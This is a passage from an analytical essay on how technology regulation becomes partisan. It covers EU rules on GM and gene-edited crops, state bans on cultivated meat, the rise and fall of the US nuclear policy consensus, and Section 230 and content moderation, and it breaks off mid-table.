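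In March 1996, after years of reassuring the public, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Later that year, the first American GM soybeans arrived in European ports, mixed in with ordinary ones. Environmental groups campaigned against them, and by 1999 large British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. European regulators weren't responsible for how Americans mixed the soybeans, but after the beef scandal, official approval did little to reassure shoppers.

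In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals. The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crop or food from October 1998 until May 2004. It passed a stricter directive in 2001 and rules on labeling and tracing in 2003, but several countries kept their own bans. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay. In 2015 the EU let each country ban GM cultivation without having to prove a danger, and 19 of the 28 members did so for all or part of their territory. European farmers now grow one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

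Even this fight didn't divide Europeans neatly into left and right. Green parties led much of the opposition, but a conservative minister banned the maize in Germany in 2009, and Hungary's right-wing government wrote GM-free agriculture into the constitution of 2011. If parties didn't divide cleanly under either a permissive rule or a strict one, the choice of rule can't be what kept them from dividing. But it may explain which side won, because slow approvals meant that very few European farmers were growing GM crops when the backlash came, so the technology had almost no local defenders.

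Gene editing, which can make a small change in a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species, reopened the argument. After the EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that edited plants were still subject to the GM rules, scientists and seed companies began lobbying for a new law. The European Parliament approved one, a regulation on "new genomic techniques," on June 17, 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to the EU's GM rules in three decades.

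The regulation sorts edited plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Few, and of a kind that conventional breeding could produce | More extensive or complex |
| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorization |
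| Labels | On seed bags only | On products, with full tracing |
| National bans on growing | No | Yes |

Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide can't qualify for category 1, and organic farmers can't use either kind. This law moves the EU some way toward the American principle. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes it as a shift to regulating edited plants by their final genetic makeup instead of the method used to make them. But older kinds of GM crop still need full authorization. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent route.

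Most of the new rules apply only from July 2028, but opponents are already challenging them in court. The campaign group GMWatch reported in September 2026 that Slovakia's government had asked the EU's highest court to review the law and that a German association of organic plant breeders had brought a separate case (*Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). The 1990 approach has lasted a long time without settling the question it was meant to settle.

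### "Make America Healthy Again"

Discover warned that American liberals and conservatives might not continue to hold similar views on GM crops, because people tend to follow political leaders. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s political shift has since provided a rough test of that warning. Kennedy spent decades as a Democratic environmental lawyer and a critic of GM crops and pesticides, then endorsed Donald Trump in 2024 and became health secretary in 2025. His movement, "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), attacks food additives, pesticides and the influence of large food companies.

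Views of the MAHA movement itself differ by party. In an April 2026 poll by the health research group KFF (2026), 41% of adults supported MAHA, and two thirds of those supporters were Republicans or leaned Republican. Kalaitzandonakes, Ellison and Coppess (2025) found in *Food System Beliefs of Make America Healthy Again Supporters* that voting for Trump in 2024 strongly predicted support. Agri-Pulse's *Survey shows views of MAHA fall along party lines* reported that 76% of very conservative people had a positive view of the movement, but so did 46% of very liberal people.

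The worries behind the movement are much less partisan. In KFF's poll, 75% of adults wanted more regulation of food additives and 64% wanted more regulation of pesticides, including majorities of both parties. In 2014, Republicans had been noticeably less worried than Democrats about pesticides. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but if anything Kennedy seems to have moved some Republicans toward the Democrats' old position. Supporters also aren't hostile to the food system in general. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues found that 76% of them thought it produced safe food, compared with 69% of other people.

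KFF's published results include no question about GM food, so they don't show whether the party gap on it has changed. There is some reason to expect the parties to divide over GM food if it becomes prominent. Voters were almost evenly split on which party would do better at keeping additives and pesticides safe, with 31% choosing Democrats, 27% Republicans and 31% neither. In Jochim's study of Congress, attention pushed the parties apart when neither had a clear lead in trust. On the other hand, E&E News' *MAHA wants more. They may turn to Democrats to get it* describes MAHA supporters frustrated with the Trump administration, and both parties might choose to compete for those voters rather than oppose them.

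### Cultivated meat

Companies make cultivated meat by taking cells from an animal and growing them in steel tanks. American regulators prepared for it early, relying on existing laws as the government had for biotechnology in 1986. In March 2019, during Trump's first term, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture agreed to divide oversight. The FDA is responsible while the cells grow, and the department takes over at harvest. Two companies got permission to sell cultivated chicken in June 2023, and at first only a couple of restaurants served it.

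Florida banned the sale of cultivated meat in May 2024, and Alabama followed within days. In 2025, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska passed bans, and Indiana and Texas each imposed a two-year ban. Republicans controlled the government in all seven states. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, presented the ban as resistance to a "global elite" that wanted to stop people from eating real meat.

Cultivated meat fitted an argument the parties were already having, because its makers had promoted it as a way to reduce the climate damage from livestock. Purdue University's *Survey reveals influences of political ideology on consumer food perceptions* (2023) reports that in surveys from 2022 and 2023, most liberals agreed with statements linking farming and meat to environmental harm and most conservatives did not. A politician could therefore attack the product as part of a climate agenda before most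 voters had an opinion of it.

Seed companies also had allies in the farmers who bought GM crops from them, whereas cultivated meat competes with ranchers. Banning cultivated meat in these states pleased ranchers, a well-organized group, and had almost no downside, because hardly anyone there made, sold or ate it. In the party competition account, these are signs of a possible political gain, and officials acted on them despite the 2019 agreement.

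The split has exceptions. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, publicly agreed with DeSantis, and some Nebraska ranchers opposed their state's ban because they preferred clear labels and open competition. The bans show only what officials did, and Democratic and Republican voters may be less divided. The federal agreement is still in force, but a company that satisfies it can't sell its chicken in Florida. Upside Foods, one of the two original companies, sued the state in 2024, arguing in part that federal poultry law overrides the ban.

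## Nuclear power: an early consensus that broke and partly returned

American officials settled the rules for nuclear power even earlier than those for genetically modified crops. Congress opened the technology to private companies in 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale civilian plant produced electricity. Politicians of both parties wanted nuclear power to succeed, and the early norm committed the government to promoting it. A small group of officials, legislators and companies ran the program with little interference until outside critics found ways to take part.

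### A closed group

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near-monopoly of nuclear technology and put the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. On August 30, 1954, President Dwight Eisenhower signed a new act that created a private nuclear power industry, according to Holl, Anders and Buck (1985), in *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*. Companies could now own reactors, and the AEC had to promote the industry as well as regulate its safety. Mazuzan and Walker, in *Controlling the Atom*, found that the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing rules that would slow the industry's growth.

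The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled nearly all nuclear legislation. It had nine members from each chamber, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed." The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* attributes the committee's rise to personalities and circumstances; Congress hadn't set out to make it so powerful. Competition among committees brings a wider range of views to most subjects, as Power Magazine points out, but the joint committee had almost no rivals on nuclear power.

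Utilities still hesitated to build reactors because one bad accident could bankrupt them. A 1957 AEC study estimated that the worst case might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8% of the estimated damage. The government would pay all but $60 million of the capped amount.

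The parties disagreed about who should build the reactors. Many Democrats wanted the government to build some itself, and a bill to do this passed the Senate in 1956 but narrowly failed in the House. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, recalls that threats of government competition helped push reluctant utilities into the business. But neither party questioned whether the country should have nuclear power, so the policy of promoting it counts as an early norm.

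The group sometimes hid its own doubts. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers found too little evidence that a reactor planned near Detroit could run safely. The AEC withheld their report and approved construction. Labor unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. By then the Price-Anderson Act had made the advisers' reports public and required a hearing on every permit. This gave critics a formal way to take part, but they rarely changed a decision.

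### How outsiders got in

Baumgartner and Jones, whose theory of sudden policy change the forum essay borrowed, call this kind of arrangement a policy monopoly. A few institutions have exclusive control of a subject, and a widely accepted idea justifies leaving it to them. For nuclear power, the idea was that experts were turning a weapon into cheap electricity. If people stop believing the idea, other institutions have a reason to step in. These institutions then give critics more publicity, which weakens the idea further. This feedback explains why a monopoly can look secure for a long time and then collapse within a few years.

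*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the outline for a later book, follows such changes using data on eight issues over periods of 50 to 80 years. Baumgartner and Jones coded magazine and newspaper coverage and used records of congressional hearings, interest groups, regulation and stock prices. They measured both the amount and the tone of coverage, because a burst of enthusiasm helps build a monopoly and a burst of criticism can destroy one.

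Most early critics lived near proposed plants. In the early 1960s, utilities dropped plans for reactors at Bodega Bay in Northern California and Ravenswood in New York City after local opposition and doubts among AEC staff. Activists from these disputes formed wider networks, according to *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022). In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, argued that the agency's radiation limits could allow thousands of extra cancer deaths a year. Journalists could now quote experts on both sides, and coverage turned more critical well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

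Members of Congress outside the joint committee also took an interest. *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress* (Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert, 1993) describes how new committees claim authority over existing issues. An environmental committee could hold hearings on the hot water that reactors released into rivers, and it had no reason to invite only witnesses who supported the industry. Critics didn't have to persuade the joint committee if another committee would hear them.

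The courts gave them a bigger opening in July 1971. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland argued that the AEC was ignoring a new environmental law, and a federal appeals court agreed. The AEC now had to make its own full study of each plant's environmental effects. Licensing stopped for about 18 months. Benson calculated the average time the AEC and its successor took to review an application:

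| | Permit to build | License to operate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved before the ruling | 14 months | 21 months |
| Under review at the time of the ruling | 40 months | 46 months |

Companies that applied for a building permit after the ruling waited 33 months on average. Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling can't explain the whole increase.

In 1972 the AEC opened hearings on the systems that cool a reactor in an emergency. Three states and an alliance of sixty groups took part, and the hearings produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. Activists accused the AEC of intimidating staff who had doubts about the systems. The accusation damaged the agency's credibility, and Congress abolished it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975, was responsible for safety but not for promoting nuclear power. Several longtime members of the joint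 committee lost their seats or retired in 1976, and Congress abolished the committee the next year.

States also became an obstacle to nuclear power. Federal courts stopped Minnesota from setting its own radiation limits, so other states opposed plants on different grounds. In 1976 California barred new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of nuclear waste, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because its stated purpose was economic. On Long Island, Suffolk County and New York State refused to cooperate on emergency plans for the finished Shoreham plant, which never entered commercial service.

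Critics usually lost the formal arguments. Terry Lodge, a lawyer who opposed nuclear plants, later said, "We were gnats flying around the giant's head." Linda Cohen, an economist whose 1979 study Benson describes, found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 objections on matters of substance. Reviews still took 11 months longer when critics raised objections about accident safety, which Cohen attributed mainly to the regulators' own uncertainty.

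### When the parties took sides

Neither party led the attack on the old arrangement. President Richard Nixon, a Republican, chose James Schlesinger to head the AEC in 1971, and Schlesinger helped persuade the agency not to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling. He then told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles. Suffolk County had a Republican executive when it turned against Shoreham's emergency plans.

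Nuclear power became tied to environmental politics gradually. The Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups, accepted a plan for a reactor at Diablo Canyon in California in 1966 but opposed new reactors in 1974. By then many environmentalists saw nuclear power as part of a larger problem. The physicist Amory Lovins argued for small, local energy sources, and one California activist condemned "the tyranny of scientific priesthood." Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that fear of nuclear risk among some elite groups was partly a substitute for broader criticism of American society. That may be true of some activists, but regulators who did not share that criticism also had doubts about safety.

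Benson found that liberal states became more likely than conservative ones to intervene in nuclear licensing during the 1970s. In their 1976 platform, Democrats called for keeping reliance on nuclear power to the minimum necessary. In 1980 they promised to retire nuclear plants as alternatives became available, while the Republican platform called for faster use of nuclear energy. Critics of nuclear power now had allies in one party, much as feminists and religious conservatives each did in the politics of abortion.

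On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted, but it released little radiation. The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* reports that 53% of Americans approved of more nuclear plants and 29% opposed them in a poll just before the accident, and that opponents became a majority for the first time afterwards. Baumgartner and Jones wrote that Americans firmly believed nuclear power was dangerous by the mid-1970s, but the poll before the accident suggests that the press and government institutions had changed more than the public had by then.

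Those national figures don't show whether Democrats reacted differently from Republicans. The Gallup series in *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* begins in 1994, fifteen years after the accident. Support among Democrats has exceeded 50% in only four of its surveys and has never passed 54%. The best evidence of an early party split therefore comes from party platforms and state governments, which had divided by about 1980.

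### What recent polls show

Support has risen in both parties since 2020, but the party gap hasn't clearly narrowed. The figures below also come from Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), its *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) and Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

| Opinion | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap | Earlier gap |
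|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor using nuclear energy (Gallup, 2025) | 74% | 46% | 28 points | Probably smaller in 2023 |
| Favor more nuclear plants (Pew, 2025) | 69% | 52% | 17 points | 16 points in 2020 |
| Government should encourage nuclear power (Pew, 2026) | 54% | 38% | 16 points | 10 points in 2022 |
| Put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup, 2026) | 52% | 42% | 10 points | Probably larger in 2021 |

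Pew groups independents with the party they lean toward, as does Gallup's 2026 analysis, but Gallup's 2025 figures treat independents separately, so the 28-point gap is hard to compare with the others. Both pollsters still found a smaller partisan gap on nuclear power than on other energy sources. The parties were 59 points apart on whether to emphasize wind power.

Party still divides opinion on nuclear power, but gender divides it more. In Gallup (2026), 61% of men and 31% of women wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, a difference three times the party gap. People were warier of a plant in their own area, with 53% opposed and 45% in favor, and the parties were 19 points apart on that question. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm with long ties to the nuclear industry, goes too far when it calls polarized opinion on nuclear energy "a thing of the past" on the grounds that most people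 hold only mild views.

### Agreement in Congress

Officials agree more than voters do. The ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed on July 9, 2024, lowers some fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors and directs the NRC to work faster. The House passed it by 393 votes to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2. These totals exaggerate the agreement somewhat, because the bill also renewed grants for fire departments. The House's 365 to 36 vote for a similar nuclear bill that February is a better measure.

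The act also required the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Congress had created the NRC because it no longer trusted one agency to both promote and police the industry. The new mission brings back some of the tension between those two jobs, though it doesn't restore the AEC's dual role.

In 2025 Republicans passed a tax law that cut back credits for wind and solar power but preserved many of the incentives for nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders meant to expand nuclear power, one of which gave the NRC 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors. In June he removed one of the agency's Democratic commissioners.

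The parties now disagree mainly about the regulator. Nuclear News' *From Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that members of both parties supported nuclear power at a House hearing in January 2026. Democrats objected to the administration's staff cuts and its moves against the NRC's independence, according to RTO Insider's *House Hearing Examines Nuclear Energy's Chances for Growth* (2026). Legis1 described a similar divide at a Senate hearing in May. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, praised the NRC for finishing one new rule more than a year early. In a statement the committee's Democrats published, he warned that nearly 40% of the staff who oversee working reactors could lose their jobs or current positions because of other changes.

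Some supporters of the industry share this concern. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, argues that nuclear rules need protection from "changing political winds" because mistakes could be serious and the public has to trust the regulator. The bills before a House hearing in June 2026 (Hill Heat, 2026) show that the two parties agree on some nuclear policy but not all of it. Two bills on faster licensing each had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, but the bill on transparency at the Energy Department had only a Democratic sponsor.

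### Why support came back

Climate change probably explains much of the shift toward nuclear power among Democratic politicians. Reactors produce electricity without burning fossil fuels, so people who wanted rapid cuts in emissions had a reason to reconsider them. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Cognition*, which advocates nuclear power, argues that this gave elites who value equality an opportunity to change their minds. The 2020 Democratic platform endorsed existing and advanced reactors. In Pew's 2025 survey, 40% of those who supported more plants gave clean or low-carbon energy as their main reason.

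Concern about climate change can't easily explain why Republican support rose just as much, since Republicans turned sharply toward fossil fuels over the same years. Energy prices may explain some of the rise. A majority of Americans opposed nuclear energy in 2016, when gasoline was cheap, and Gallup suggests that high inflation since 2021 may have helped support recover. This is an inference from timing, and nobody has shown how much prices mattered.

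Demand from AI data centers came too late to start the recovery. The House voted 361 to 10 in December 2018 for a law to modernize nuclear licensing, and public support was rising before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But the demand has given both parties another reason to support nuclear power. A House hearing record cites an Energy Department forecast that data centers will use as much as 12% of American electricity in 2028. Technology companies have agreed to buy power from plants whose owners plan to restart them, including an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, wants new reactors, though the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025) reported that the issue still divides Democrats.

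The two parties therefore reached similar policies for partly different reasons, and neither was returning to the bargain of 1954. One part of that bargain, the Price-Anderson Act, did survive. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years, after changing it to make the industry pay more of the cost of an accident. Plant owners rely on the act's liability cap, so it has had organized defenders through every change in public opinion. The act is a good example of policy feedback, but it didn't keep nuclear power itself out of party politics.

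### France and Germany

France committed to nuclear power with even less public involvement than the United States. In March 1974, after oil prices had soared, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge building program without a vote in parliament. The state owned the electricity company, and the Communist Party and the largest union supported nuclear power. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, canceled one disputed plant after becoming president in 1981 but continued the program. Reactors soon supplied most of France's electricity. A 2015 law called for cutting their share to 50 percent, but parliament dropped that target in 2023, and France now plans new reactors.

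West Germany's main parties also supported nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s. Local people occupied a building site at Wyhl in 1975, and opponents could also challenge plants through the courts and state governments. The Green Party entered the national parliament in 1983 under an electoral system that gives small parties seats. The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. They later governed with the Greens and agreed to close the plants. Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the plants' lives in 2010 but reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in Japan the next year. Parliament approved the phaseout by 513 votes to 79, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023.

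A consensus that excludes critics can evidently last for decades if those critics have few ways to challenge it. Benson cites a comparison of Japan and the United States that similarly traces the American conflict to the many institutions that could block or delay a decision. French critics had fewer such institutions to turn to than German or American critics did. But France also had little coal or gas, while Germany had plenty of coal, so political institutions may not explain the whole difference.

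### Was exclusion to blame?

Skeptics can explain the American collapse without mentioning exclusion. Reactors cost far more than utilities had budgeted, interest rates rose, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecasters had expected. Then the accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public. On this view, a more open process in the 1950s would have led to the same result, perhaps sooner.

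The timing supports this account for only some parts of the collapse. Reactor orders peaked after licensing disputes had become common, according to Bernard Cohen, so opposition alone didn't stop utilities from wanting reactors. Cost and weak demand better explain why the orders stopped, although stricter regulation also raised costs, and researchers still disagree about how much. Public support lasted until the Three Mile Island accident. But the AEC and the joint committee were both gone by then, and costs alone don't explain why Congress stopped trusting them.

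Secrecy is a better explanation for that loss of trust. In the mid-1960s the AEC updated its study of the worst possible accident, got more alarming results, and didn't release them until 1973. A more open agency would still have faced opponents, but they couldn't have accused it of hiding those results. The recombinant DNA rules, which outsiders helped shape within a few years, have lasted much longer than the AEC did. But ordinary gene splicing also turned out to be much cheaper and safer than nuclear power.

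Opening the process may even have made the plants safer. Benson found that reactors whose operating-license reviews took 1% longer had about 0.4% fewer low-level safety incidents once they were running. The study controlled for factors including the reactor's age and design, but it can't prove that the longer review caused the difference. If it did, some of the delay that the industry blamed on its critics made reactors safer.

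## Social media moderation: when enforcement falls unevenly on the parties

In 1995 Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, looked for an issue on which the parties had not yet taken sides. They had decided over lunch that members of Congress rarely wrote laws together because they kept arguing about the same old subjects. Cox (2020) recalls that they wanted a new problem to which nobody would have a "knee-jerk response." They chose speech on the internet and wrote what became Section 230, which protects websites both when they remove users' posts and when they leave them up. The law has lasted thirty years, but the parties ended up fighting over content moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove, label or hide.

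### A law that left the choices to companies

Two New York court decisions had made it legally riskier for an online service to try to keep its discussions civil than to leave them alone. CompuServe did nothing to control what its users wrote, and a court held that it wasn't liable for their posts. Prodigy asked users not to insult or harass each other, and in 1995 a judge ruled that this made it responsible for an anonymous post accusing an investment bank of fraud.

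The Senate was more worried about pornography. In June 1995 it voted 84 to 16 for a proposal by James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, to make it a crime to post indecent material where children could see it. Cox and Wyden offered their bill as an alternative that would encourage companies and parents to filter such material. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Nancy Pelosi, then a Democratic representative, criticized Exon's approach. In August the House adopted the Cox-Wyden amendment by 420 votes to 4. Congress enacted both measures in 1996, and the Supreme Court struck down key parts of the indecency rules the next year.

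The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that the law keeps courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects a website that removes material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable," even if the Constitution protects that material from government censorship. Federal criminal law still applies, including the laws against sexual exploitation of children, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

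Section 230 was a very strong early norm. It passed the House almost unanimously, had the force of law, and helped create an industry that depended on it. But Congress agreed only on who should decide what to remove. Members in 1995 had in mind pornography and insults on message boards, and had no reason to ask whether a company should ban a president.

### Two voluntary agreements

By the late 2010s a few companies were making moderation decisions for billions of people, and outsiders tried to set standards for how they did it. In February 2018 a small group of advocates and academics met in Santa Clara, California, alongside a conference on moderation, and wrote three principles. The Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* summarizes them. Companies should publish how many posts and accounts they remove, tell affected users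 why, and let them appeal. Companies including Apple, Facebook, Google, Reddit and Twitter endorsed the principles, but the coalition behind the principles later acknowledged that "very few companies have fully met" them.

In March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Governments and technology companies responded two months later with the Christchurch Call, a pledge to work against terrorist and violent extremist material online. DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* (2019) describes it as the first major international statement that governments and large Silicon Valley companies had signed together. First Amendment Watch counted 18 countries and five companies among the signers.

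The Trump administration supported the pledge's goals but declined to sign, citing free speech. Hours later, Vice reported, the White House opened an online form for people who thought platforms had censored them for their political views. The United States joined under President Biden in May 2021 (*Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2021). The American position changed with the president's party, although hardly anyone in either party defended terrorist videos.

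The Santa Clara Principles never became a partisan issue, probably because few voters had heard of them and because people of any party benefit when a platform explains its moderation decisions and lets users appeal them. Texas Republicans later put similar requirements into a law meant to stop platforms from censoring conservatives.

### The party gap from 2018 to 2025

Pew Research Center has asked Americans four times whether the government should take steps to restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information, or protect that freedom, even if people can then publish false information. The table combines Pew's *How Americans view government restriction of false information online* (2021) with later results.

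| Year | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Protect freedom of information | 57% | 60% | 3 points |
| 2021 | Protect freedom of information | At most 35% | 70% | At least 35 points |
| 2023 | Restrict false information | 70% | 39% | 31 points |
| 2025 | Restrict false information | 58% | 43% | 15 points |

The 2021 figure for Democrats is an upper limit, because 65% of them chose restrictions. Nearly everyone picks one of the two answers, so the gap between the parties is about the same for both. In 2023, for example, Scripps News reported that nearly 60% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats put freedom of information first, again a gap of about 31 points.

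The gap therefore grew by at least 32 points in three years, then shrank by more than half. Most of the movement came from Democrats. The share who put freedom first fell from 57% to 28% between 2018 and 2023, while Republicans moved away from restrictions and then back to about where they had started. Between 2023 and 2025, support for restrictions fell by 12 points among Democrats and rose by 4 among Republicans.

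Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) reports that Democrats were most supportive of government restrictions when Biden was president and least supportive when Trump was. People's answers seem to depend partly on who would do the restricting. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed less for restrictions by technology companies than for government restrictions, from about 34 points in 2023 to 26 in 2025.

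A newer poll suggests that Democrats are now warier than Republicans of government control over speech. In April 2026 the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether they worried more about fake news or about the federal government deciding what to allow. The government was the greater worry for 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. The question is too different from Pew's to extend that series. But if the parties can switch positions on free speech when the presidency passes from one to the other, the side each takes may be nearly as accidental as in the experiments by Macy and colleagues.

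### How moderation became a party matter

In May 2016 former Facebook contractors told the technology site Gizmodo that colleagues had kept conservative stories off the platform's list of trending news. Facebook said it found no evidence of systematic bias. After that year's election, American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had interfered to help Trump, partly through social media. Critics on the left began to complain that platforms removed too little content, while critics on the right complained that they removed too much.

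The pandemic gave social media companies far more to remove, and some of their decisions later looked wrong. In February 2021 Facebook banned the claim that the coronavirus was man-made. It lifted the ban in May, as more scientists and officials took a laboratory origin seriously. In October 2020 Twitter had blocked links to a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, and its chief executive said within days that this had been wrong.

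Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Within two days, Facebook and Twitter had suspended his accounts, citing the risk of more violence. In the abstract, both parties can easily accept a rule against encouraging violence, but enforcing it against Trump meant that private companies were silencing the Republican Party's leader.

Republican-controlled Florida and Texas passed laws in response that year. Florida's law penalized platforms for banning political candidates. Texas's law barred large platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed, and required them to publish removal figures, explain their decisions and hear appeals.

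In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases over both laws back to the lower courts for more analysis, but a majority wrote that a platform exercises its own freedom of speech when it chooses what to show in its main feed. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same summer, the plaintiffs accused the Biden administration of pressuring platforms to remove posts about the pandemic and elections. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that they had no standing to sue, so it never decided whether the pressure was legal.

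In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Facebook's owner Meta announced it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta's chief, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. On his first day back, Trump signed an order on "ending federal censorship." Calvert (2025) notes that the order criticized the Biden administration for pressing platforms to remove conservative content. In February, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, opened an inquiry into whether platforms had wrongly restricted people for their views. In May, the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans.

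Meta could easily end fact-checking because it was only company policy. Section 230 is a federal law and has been harder to remove, though it did not keep moderation from becoming a partisan issue. Politicians in both parties have called for its repeal, but some want platforms to take down more content and others want them to take down less. The Congressional Research Service describes bills of both kinds. Like the Republicans who tried to repeal Obamacare, opponents of Section 230 agree on repeal but not on what should follow. The companies it protects also have an interest in defending it.

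### Can a neutral rule punish one party more?

Conservatives who say platforms suspended them more often are right, at least about Twitter after the 2020 election. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a *Nature* study in which Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined whether this was evidence of bias.

The researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Trump and half supporting Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

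The researchers also looked at the news these people had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

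An invented example shows how a rule that ignores party can still have this effect:

*Two groups have 1,000 accounts each. In one group 200 accounts often share hoaxes, and in the other 50 do.*
*A company suspends half of all the accounts that often share hoaxes, which means 100 from one group and 25 from the other.*

People in the first group are four times as likely to lose their accounts, although the company never looked at anyone's politics.

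The study doesn't show why Twitter suspended any particular person. In January 2021 the company removed more than 70,000 accounts that promoted QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, so links to poor news sites may have had little to do with many of the suspensions. David Rand, one of the researchers, cautions that the users in the study don't represent Americans in general. The findings don't rule out some bias by Twitter, but they do establish that a lopsided suspension rate can't prove bias by itself.

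Conservatives reply that the bias comes in earlier, when somebody decides what counts as misinformation. The libertarian magazine Reason thought the study cast doubt on JD Vance's charge of political bias, but expected readers to object to the word "misinformation." Facebook, for example, banned claims that the virus was man-made, treating an open question as settled. Companies also choose which subjects to police. If they concentrate on vaccines and elections and ignore subjects on which liberals are more often wrong, the system can be unfair even if they judge each post fairly.

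Ratings by politically balanced groups partly address this. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes instead of expert judgments. Community Notes is a system on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users propose corrections to each other's posts. A note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it.

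Between January 2023 and June 2024, Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that attracted a proposed note and 70% of those whose notes readers rated helpful. Republicans wrote 2.3 times as many posts with helpful notes as Democrats did, although Democrats posted more overall. The Republican share rose once a note needed approval from both sides, whereas it should have fallen if left-leaning users had simply been targeting Republicans. The imbalance was largest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with helpful notes.

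This is strong evidence against the idea that fact-checkers invented the difference. It doesn't fully answer the conservative objection, because users still chose which posts to challenge, and a post can be misleading without deserving removal. The researchers also had to infer each person's party, mostly from the accounts they followed.

Whether a norm survives may depend less on why enforcement is uneven than on how uneven it is. Politicians whose supporters lose their accounts four times as often as the other party's have a reason to attack the rule, whether or not it is fair. A company could even out the numbers by punishing Republicans less for the same behavior, but Democrats would then have a fair complaint.

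### Agreeing that something is false

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tested whether the parties would agree on what to remove if they agreed on what was true. In the summer of 2021, they showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two political headlines each, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false.

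The study tested three possible reasons for disagreement: partisans might believe different things, want to protect falsehoods that help their own side, or disagree about whether to remove falsehoods at all. The last reason mattered most.

| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
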